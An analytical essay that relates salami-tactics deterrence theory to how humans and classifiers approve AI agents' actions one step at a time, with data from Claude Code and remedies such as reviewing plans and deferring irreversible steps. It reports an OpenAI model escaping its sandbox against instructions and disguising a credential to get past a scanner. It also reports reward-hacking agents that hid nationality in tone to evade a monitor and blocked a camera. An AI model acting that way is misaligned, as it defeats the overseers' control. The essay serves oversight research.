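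Schelling's idea of responding occasionally and unpredictably has the weakest support. The closest thing to a test came in 1961, when Clay brought up tanks over a document check, but the East German guards went on checking documents. The consequences could have been very serious. A risk of accidental escalation also may not let a government keep smaller conventional forces. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models conventional fighting that might turn nuclear by accident and finds that deterrence may then require larger ones. A defender might still gain something from being hard to predict, but no case here shows that it worked.

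### When small steps mean that deterrence is working

A challenger may take small steps because it does not dare take a large one. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an apparent failure of deterrence can therefore be a partial success. On this view, Russia's methods in Ukraine between 2014 and 2021 were a second-best choice for a government that feared a larger war.

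A challenger may take small steps because the threat of war restrains it or because it prefers to work that way. One proposed test is whether it limits itself more where the defender is readier to fight. If it does, the threat of war is restraining it. If it behaves the same everywhere, small steps are probably its preferred method. An article for E-International Relations compares three countries. Russia was linked to cyberattacks on Estonia, a NATO member, in 2007. It sent a conventional army into Georgia, which had little prospect of NATO help. Ukraine, which borders several NATO members, fell in between. The same researchers also analysed 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018 and found that Russia acted less intensely against NATO members.

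The statistical pattern is better evidence than the three countries. Ukraine looks like the milder case only if measured by violence. Russia annexed Crimea but not South Ossetia, and it needed few shots in Crimea because the garrisons mostly did not resist. The countries that joined NATO may also differ from the others in ways that affected what Russia wanted from them. The published conclusion that NATO's threat restrained Russia "in part" is suitably modest.

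By this argument, denial can make war more likely. Suppose a challenger expects to gain 10 from small steps, 4 from a war and nothing from leaving things alone, so it takes the small steps. If the defender gets better at blocking them and reduces their value to 2, war becomes the challenger's best choice. If the challenger had instead expected to lose from a war, the same improvement would have left it with little to gain from any attack. Better defence against small steps is therefore safest where a large attack is already unattractive, as it was for the Soviets in Berlin.

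Gannon and his colleagues warned of this danger in Ukraine less than six weeks before the full invasion. They wrote that Ukraine had become better at fighting the separatists and that Russia was losing with its existing methods. They suggested that governments might sometimes do better to tolerate low-level conflict than to prevent it. The invasion fit their warning well. But the army that Ukraine rebuilt after 2014 also helped save Kyiv, so it is far from clear that Ukraine should have prepared less.

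In Fearon's model, the challenger keeps each slice small because it fears war, but the defender can still end up with nothing. Deterrence then slows the loss, which may help the defender a great deal if it uses the time to arm.

### When the response makes things worse

The political scientist Robert Jervis helped develop the spiral model in the 1970s. In this model, a government takes a precaution that it regards as defensive. Its rival sees a threat and takes a precaution of its own. The first government knows it meant no harm, so it takes this reaction as proof of hostility and goes further. *What is Escalation?* (2024) contrasts this with deterrence theory, in which toughness persuades the other side to give way instead of provoking more toughness.

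The idea of salami tactics can contribute to such a spiral because it encourages a defender to see every small act as part of a plan, when some are accidents, an officer's bid for promotion, or reactions to something the defender did. Siachen is the clearest example. India's attempt to forestall a Pakistani seizure there gave Pakistan a grievance and a precedent, which helped cause another fait accompli, and a war, at Kargil.

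Georgia's observation post in 2019 set off a smaller reaction of the same kind. Such reactions are hard to weigh, because an expansionist challenger would also claim that the defender had provoked it. Germany in the 1930s is the obvious case against relying on the spiral model. Britain made concessions and avoided alliances that might alarm Hitler, but Germany kept expanding.

A defender therefore risks either resisting a harmless rival or failing to resist an expansionist one. Suppose that the first mistake would do four times as much harm as the second, and that resistance always stops a real expansionist and does no other harm. The defender should then resist only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that it faces an expansionist. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, 50 per cent would be enough. Early steps are small, so failing to resist one does little harm by itself and waiting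 looks sensible. But the full loss may include all the later steps, and the defender is unsure whether those will come.

A response works better when a rival with limited aims would have no reason to fear it. The Berlin airlift threatened nothing the Soviets held, and West Berlin's garrison was far too small to attack anyone. India's rule against crossing the Line of Control similarly limited the threat to Pakistan, though Indian infantry suffered terrible losses as a result. Placing new forces on unoccupied disputed ground is much riskier, because it looks the same whether the government is trying to prevent a seizure or carry one out.

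### Is "gray zone" a useful category?

Much of the advice to governments about small steps now uses the term "gray zone", which critics have attacked almost since it became popular. Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*, objected that people were applying it to Russia's disguised troops in Crimea, Chinese claims at sea and the brutal wars in Syria and Iraq, which have very little in common. He also thought the idea seemed new only because people had forgotten older ones, including salami-slicing and compellence. Pakistan, for example, had long supported insurgents in India on the assumption that India would not retaliate.

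Mazarr replied a week later in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015) that Elkus was right about the muddle and the lack of novelty, "but only to a degree". He argued that states that want change but fear escalation and economic damage do look for subtler methods, and that their campaigns are identifiable. Elkus answered in War on the Rocks' *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015) that Mazarr had conceded his main points. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), Hal Brands narrowed "gray zone" to coercive, aggressive activity deliberately kept below open war between states, which would exclude most of the fighting in Syria.

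In *Blurred Lines*, Stoker and Whiteside (2020) want to drop the term "gray zone." Their most serious complaint is that it confuses war with peace. They argue that states can compete bitterly while at peace, but a state in an armed conflict is at war. Calling Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine a gray-zone conflict made it seem doubtful that a war had started in Donbas. A 2026 Atlantic Council article makes the related argument that the phrase obscures a struggle over who controls the world order.

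In 2021 Maass found the gray zone too broad a category to guide policy, but he now defends a narrower version. He defines it as aggression short of war and says it deserves a name because it leaves the defender to decide whether to escalate. This answers part of the objection, since he no longer treats the gray zone as a mixture of war and peace. But he still lists Crimea as an example. The International Criminal Court's statute, which he quotes, counts military occupation and forcible annexation as acts of aggression by armed force, so by that standard Crimea was not short of war.

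The term "gray zone" does little harm as a loose label for a range of methods, but it is much less useful for choosing a response, because election interference, a water cannon and an artificial island call for different ones. Jackson's older scheme, which sorts faits accomplis by whether they are sudden or gradual and whether they involve a threat, is more practical. North Korea's limited attacks on the South are gradual and threatening, while Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 was sudden and involved no threat. The question in the title of Milevski's *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?* (2024) is hard to answer for a gray zone but easier for a particular reef or road, because a defender can at least check who controls it.

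## AI agents whose actions are approved one at a time

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running programs or clicking through web pages. One request to fix a bug can lead to hundreds of actions, and a person or an automated check has to allow or refuse the risky ones. Much like the governments in the earlier cases, the reviewer judges a series of small steps, though usually no opponent has planned the series.

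### What the approver sees

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it can read and search a project's files freely, but it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The request shows a short description and the exact command. In Anthropic's example, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and similar commands without further requests, hand later decisions to an automated check, or refuse.

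Each approval request covers only the next action, so the user has to remember or look up what the agent has already done. Plan mode comes closer to letting the user decide on the whole task. The agent studies the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan.

### How one answer becomes a rule

When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command, Claude Code usually saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds the project's code. For example, a rule can cover all commands that begin with `npm test`. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the request can show everything the new rule would allow.

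Users can also write their own rules, which are often much broader. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it has just written. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

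A user who clicks "don't ask again" to get past a tedious request in March saves a rule that still applies in June, when the agent may be doing something quite different. The user can look up and delete saved rules, but has to think of doing so.

### When a second model decides

In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which software makes most of these approval decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and for interactive terminal sessions on nearly all accounts by late November. New users who want to approve each action themselves therefore have to select that option.

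Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's own rules, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then allows most reading, and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders. The agent gets a reason for the block and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Only blocked actions count, so a long run of approved ones never triggers this.

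The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise argue the classifier into a bad decision. So although the classifier rules on one action at a time, its input covers more of the session than the short request shown to a user.

Anthropic has also tried to stop one approval from becoming a general permission. For example, an agent may want to force-push, which means overwriting the history of a shared copy of the code. If the user says only "you can force-push", the classifier still blocks it, because the user has to name the branch (the line of work) that would be overwritten. Even then, the approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing one. A prohibition lasts until the user lifts it, but the classifier can stop enforcing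 it if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because of an earlier approval of a similar action. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

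### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic, which gave the figure as 93 per cent in an earlier post. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve requests without reading them.

They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect approver would still approve 99 per cent. Nor can the rate show whether the 3 per cent that users refused were the right ones to refuse. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which at least shows that they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, few of which have much to do with noticing a dangerous command.

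A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

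Combining the testers' review with auto mode wouldn't have helped much. A human reviewer is most useful as a backup when they notice what software misses, and the testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. The other 110 got past both.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. That fits with repetition reducing attention, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous request was random. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

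The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer would probably approve dangerous commands against her own company's database less often than the testers did, but this study can't be used to estimate how much less often. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

From May to June 2026, the company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and they may prefer to approve by hand when the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

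Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 per cent, as Blockchain News reports. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

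These figures predate auto mode, so automatic approval here did not mean that a classifier had checked each action.

Anthropic describes the change as trust building up steadily, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also notes that manual approval was then the default, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences as they learned the product. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start than those who stopped after ten.

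The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. They seem to move from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. But part of the rise may occur because users who have switched off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas users who approve every action can stop it by refusing one. Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time. A user who notices late can restore a badly edited file but can't take back an email that has already been sent.

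### An experiment with jars of pennies

Anthropic's study tested whether people notice one abruptly dangerous command among many ordinary ones. It did not test whether they accept more when the requests get worse gradually. The closest experiment on that question did not involve AI.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants accepted or rejected each estimate. To accept one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount.

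The experimenters split the participants into two equal groups. The abrupt group saw estimates that stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. The gradual group saw estimates that rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14, passing the permitted 10 per cent in the fourth round. Both groups judged identical estimates from the eleventh round to the sixteenth. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent.

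Participants earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. In a random tenth of cases, the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if they had approved one that was too far off. Approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so signing a false statement was slightly profitable. Both groups had the same incentive, so money alone can't explain the difference between them.

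Even the abrupt group got used to the inflated estimates. It approved 3 per cent of them in the eleventh round and 37 per cent in the sixteenth, though the estimates had stopped rising.

A second study, with 74 people, repeated the procedure for twelve rounds and then paid participants for accurate estimates of their own. In the last two rounds of approvals, the gradual group again accepted more, 43 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Participants' own estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The gradual increase therefore seemed to have raised people's estimates by about a dollar, far too little to suggest that they believed the $14 figure.

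The result would be very relevant to agents if it were reliable, but Max Bazerman, one of the paper's authors, says he has lost faith in its claims and no longer stands by them. In a statement dated February 2025 on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. He also reports that Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

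*The Fraudulent Science of Success* reports that Harvard Business School concluded in a separate investigation that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies it. The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the penny data, though the misconduct finding doesn't settle whether anything was wrong with them. People may still be more lenient towards gradual change, but this experiment isn't good evidence that they are.

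### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain an agent's actions. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

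In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and submitted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

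In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was trying to get round the scanner.

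OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. The company's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and many of its safeguards judged each action separately. OpenAI argues that every action in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

The company used the incidents to write new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. In the case of the disguised credential, a check on the second attempt alone might find nothing wrong, but that attempt is much easier to recognise as another try at the same thing when the blocked first attempt is reviewed with it.

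OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It does not give numbers or report how often the monitor stopped harmless work. The test was also fairly easy, because the company had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these.

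One of the misses labeled "low-severity" looks more serious than that. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published the account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

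### Small steps or single breaches?

Neither of OpenAI's two main incidents is really a series of small steps. The GitHub submission broke a clear instruction in a single action. The model spent an hour looking for a way out, but nobody had approved a smaller post first, and no approver had gradually become more lenient.

The disguised credential is somewhat closer to salami tactics, because the model had changed something forbidden into a form that an automated scanner might pass. But the model was pursuing other people's private solutions from the start. After the scanner refused its first attempt, it tried the same breach again, and the first attempt had gained it nothing to build on.

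Another of the misses is closer to gradual widening. A resource the model had been using disappeared, so it began to explore the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, which it had no good reason to do. Each step modestly extended the search for the missing resource.

Most incidents that Anthropic describes are single actions that went too far. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the code when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In a case from Anthropic's later post, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A careful approver could have caught either action by reviewing that request alone.

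Both companies chose which incidents to publish, though, and a single breach is much easier to notice than a slow change in what an agent does. An engineer who finds a deleted branch will report it, but it is less clear when anyone would report an agent that gradually began doing more than its user had decided to allow.

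## Which parts of the theory apply to approving AI actions

Nobody seems to have applied Schelling's account of salami tactics to the approval of an AI agent's actions. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) borrows the name for the reverse situation, in which a person sends a language model a series of mild requests whose answers add up to something it would have refused outright. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses Schelling's ideas to study how AI models play simulated nuclear crises. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is closer because it deals with agents whose permitted actions combine into something forbidden, but it builds on research into security warnings and people's reliance on automation. The comparison below is therefore an analogy that no experiment has tested, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

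### Asking first, or acting and reporting

When an agent asks before acting, its approver can prevent the action by refusing, so the approver doesn't face a fait accompli. This is a stronger position than a defender has before a challenger moves, because the defender can only threaten a response and hope the threat deters the challenger.

An agent that acts and then reports does present a fait accompli, and the approver may be unable to reverse it.

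In the same session, an agent can ask permission for some actions and report others only after taking them. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking. Anthropic accepts this because users can review those edits in version control, which keeps the earlier versions. If a user saves a "don't ask again" rule, the agent also stops requesting approval for the actions it covers and only reports them afterward. Even a request can end in a fait accompli if the action does more than its description suggests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

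### Five requests to move a company's records

In Maass's model, a defender should accept a step when r > v(i + x). For someone approving an agent's actions, the letters stand for the following:

- i is the harm to expect from this action by itself.
- x is the further harm to expect from later actions if this one goes ahead.
- r is what refusing costs, including the time spent checking, the delay and the value of any good work that the refusal holds up.
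- v is the probability that refusing prevents the harm. If the agent has already acted, v is the probability that someone can undo the action.

When the agent asks first, v is high but still below 1, because a check can miss the problem and the agent may reach the same result another way, as OpenAI's model did with its disguised credential. r should include the value of good work because an agent, unlike a rival state, works for the person who approves its actions, and most of what it does is useful.

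Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system, and an employee approves its actions one at a time. There is a 5 per cent chance that the new copy is seriously faulty. Rebuilding the missing information without the old records would take 1,000 hours, so destroying the last copy of them means an expected loss of 50 hours. Refusing a request long enough to check it takes 4 hours and prevents the harm nine times out of ten, so r = 4 and v = 0.9.

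| Request | Why it seems reasonable | i, judged alone (hours) | v × i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records to the new system | The old records stay as they are | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Enter new records only in the new system | Staff shouldn't have to type everything twice | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3. Stop the nightly backups of the old system | Its contents no longer change | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Delete the stored backups | The old server still holds everything | 1 | 0.9 |
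| 5. Wipe the old server | Nobody has used it for a month | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The second request carries some risk because staff would have to retype 40 hours of new entries if the company went back to the old system. For the fourth, the employee allows for a 2 per cent chance that the old server will fail when someone needs it. For the fifth, the employee assumes that the company still has backups and that they would work 95 per cent of the time. Every figure in the last column is below 4, so the employee approves all five requests. The individual estimates of harm add up to 5.5 hours, but the expected loss after all five actions is 50 hours because the company can no longer restore the old system.

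The employee wrongly approves the fifth request because they are relying on backups that the fourth request deleted. Someone who remembered the fourth request would set i at 50, which makes v × i 45, and would refuse.

A careful approver might have refused the fourth request because of x. Once the backups are gone, the old server holds the last good copy, and x is 50 hours multiplied by the chance that someone will approve wiping it without realising this. If that chance is above about 7 per cent, v(i + x) is more than 4, so the employee should approve the fourth request only if they are at least 93 per cent sure that whoever handles the fifth will catch the problem. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, so that much confidence is hard to justify.

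In the earlier ten-step example, the defender had less to save at each step and eventually had no reason to resist. Here nearly all the loss comes with the final action, so a late refusal works as well as an early one if the approver recognises what is about to happen. Once the agent has wiped the server, v is zero and the approver, like Spain in Florida, gains nothing from understanding the situation correctly.

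### Where approvers resemble defenders

The records example shows how judging each action alone can hide the total. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on the same problem. In each task, a careful reader would find harm only by considering the instruction and all the screens together. The harm depends on a fact about a person, a fact about an object and a link between them, and no page contains two of these. For example, the three could be an allergy, a list of ingredients and an order form. *SEAM* tests whether agents act on such combinations. An approver who sees only the order form has even less chance of noticing one.

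Labelling dangerous commands in advance doesn't fully solve this. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and its software refers three of them to a person by default. Whoever runs the system has to supply the backups and recovery commands that make an action reversible. Wiping the company's old server was reversible until somebody deleted the backups, although the command never changed.

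Earlier approvals also serve as precedents, like the squatters' rights in Schelling's comparison. Anthropic tried to stop its classifier from mistaking an earlier approval for consent to a new action, but every rewording of the classifier's instructions it tried did more harm than good. Delegation causes a related problem, because an agent that hands part of its task to a second agent writes that agent's instructions, and the second agent's classifier would treat them as the user's own. A soldier on a remote frontier can likewise find it hard to tell whether the capital approved his officer's orders. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions before the handover.

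Vague limits make small oversteps more likely in both settings. One user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent met a login error and began searching through files for other credentials. A third retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. A challenger looks for gaps in the limits, whereas an agent has to fill them because no instruction covers every detail. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

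Certainty can also come too late. If the company discovers at the end of the year that the new system cut off every long note in its customer files, it will have a good reason to have refused the fifth request, but the old records will be gone. In contrast, India could still retake the peaks above Kargil even though it was slow to understand what had happened there.

Few systems prepare for problems that are discovered late. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back errors. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that an undo has to be prepared beforehand because a command that deletes a database, for example, also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Its tools therefore save a copy before running such a command.

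### Where the comparison breaks down

Limited attention constrains approvers much as fear of escalation constrains governments. The Georgian government would stop every fence if stopping each one took only four hours' work and carried no risk of war. Refusing an agent's request carries no such risk, but an agent may make hundreds of requests, most of them harmless, and spending four hours on each would take longer than doing the job by hand. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse. Showing more resolve would do little about that, but fewer requests and quicker checks would help.

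An approver can also demand the whole plan before work begins. A challenger would be unlikely to share its plan, and the defender would have no reason to believe it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the intended workflow and then confirming any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving actions one at a time is already under strain and lists reviewing plans among the alternatives. But a plan helps only if someone notices when the agent departs from it.

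Software can log every action, so the approver can have a complete record, whereas Indian patrols learned where the intruders were by coming under fire. But somebody still has to read the log. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that several said they skipped the reasoning an agent displays because there was too much of it. Only 30.8 per cent of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step.

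The approver's side can even decide what the agent is able to do. Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into containment, which restricts the files, machines and networks an agent can reach. This is a form of denial that few defenders could achieve so easily. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete backups, a person would have had to delete them.

The largest difference is that an AI agent's actions can add up to harm even if the agent has no hidden aim. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, misjudge how far an action reaches, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. In describing auto mode, the company said it did not see the last of these in practice. British ministers needed to know what Hitler wanted, but the employee could lose the records even while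 knowing exactly what the records agent was trying to do. For the same reason, Schelling's advice to be occasionally unreasonable is of little use against an agent that is not testing anyone.

### Training an agent not to set up later gains

Training can, however, produce an agent that takes one step to make the next possible. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. Early actions get credit for the rewards that follow, so an agent may learn to do something pointless or harmful in itself because it leads to a reward later.

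Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call one result of this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high reward by a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of the steps are necessary for that reward but insufficient alone. Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary training favours the action a, in situation s, that maximises

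r(s, a) + the expected rewards from later steps.

MONA leaves out those later rewards and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer rates the action without seeing how it turns out. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training doesn't reward steps whose value the overseer can't see.

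The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which earned a high reward for poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model never set off the monitor but learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English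 applicant with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the original data from a version using a neural network. In those data, the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and the MONA agent in none.

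These results depend on keeping approval separate from outcomes. In one variation on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the agent's approval came from scoring the copy's decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, and the agent still has a reason to make its current action look good to the overseer.

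MONA also limits performance, because an agent trained with it won't learn brilliant strategies that its overseer can't recognise, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using the method on current systems and recommend better monitoring first. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a learned one. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. This was a small pilot with very short training, and an agent that achieves so little has few chances to cheat.

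In Maass's terms, MONA replaces y, the expected further gains, with the overseer's own forecast in what the agent learns to pursue. A government can't do this to a rival state and can only make further gains harder to get or less likely to last. But MONA would not necessarily have saved the company's records. That agent wasn't taking any action to set up a later one, and an overseer who thought each of the five actions sensible would have rated them all highly.

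### Three remedies

The company could have approved an end state instead of five separate actions. The employee would then have estimated i + x once, for the whole job. "Move the records and retire the old system" would have permitted everything the agent did. "Every record matches in full, and the old system can be restored until 31 December" would have ruled out the last two actions as a pair. The wording therefore has to include what must remain possible. Like Kennedy's three essentials for Berlin, a stated end also implies that anything it leaves out is allowed. Teaching slides from UT Austin add a stricter check for serious effects, under which a person must have accepted the exact effect and the action is rejected if any detail has changed. For deleting data, the slides suggest requiring two people.

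Reviewing the whole sequence directly addresses the employee's mistake. A reviewer who saw the fourth and fifth requests together would put i at 50 hours instead of 2.5, even without knowing the copy was faulty. The review has to happen before the server is wiped, because a later review could only explain the loss. *Cordon* (2026) does this by holding back an agent's effects on the outside world until software has checked the sequence against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy.

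Leaving all review to the end can waste work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at points along the way cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. These results don't show that participants caught more dangerous actions.

Taking irreversible steps last keeps v high for as long as possible and gives faults time to appear. Suppose keeping the old server until the end of the year costs the equivalent of 6 hours, and a faulty copy has an 80 per cent chance of being discovered by then. The expected loss falls from 50 hours to 10. *POLAR* (2026) proposes showing the approver how to recover from an action before they approve it. At the fifth request, there would have been no recovery steps to show, which is a much clearer warning than the name of a command.

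This seems the best of the three for the records, because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. It suits other jobs less well, since an agent may have to email customers or make a payment halfway through, and a privacy rule may require a company to delete data by a certain date. *Can You Undo It?* points out that an action may also hurt people in the meantime, even if someone can make up for it later.

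### The cost of refusing harmless work

All three remedies sometimes hold up harmless actions. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. With the second stage added, the classifier missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, the rates given earlier.

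Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten and block about 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions. Using the first stage alone on every action would therefore block roughly 800 more harmless actions for each extra dangerous one caught. If each mistaken block wastes a minute, that is about 13 hours, which would be well worth losing to save the company's last good records but not to save a draft.

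A company could reserve the stricter filter for actions it can't undo. *MemTX* (2026) makes a similar division, holding irreversible actions until the agent has committed to its plan and letting reversible ones run. If one action in fifty were irreversible and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter filter would wrongly block about 17 actions instead of 850. The company would have to consider what the agent had already done when classifying each action, or it would still treat wiping the old server as reversible after the backups were gone.
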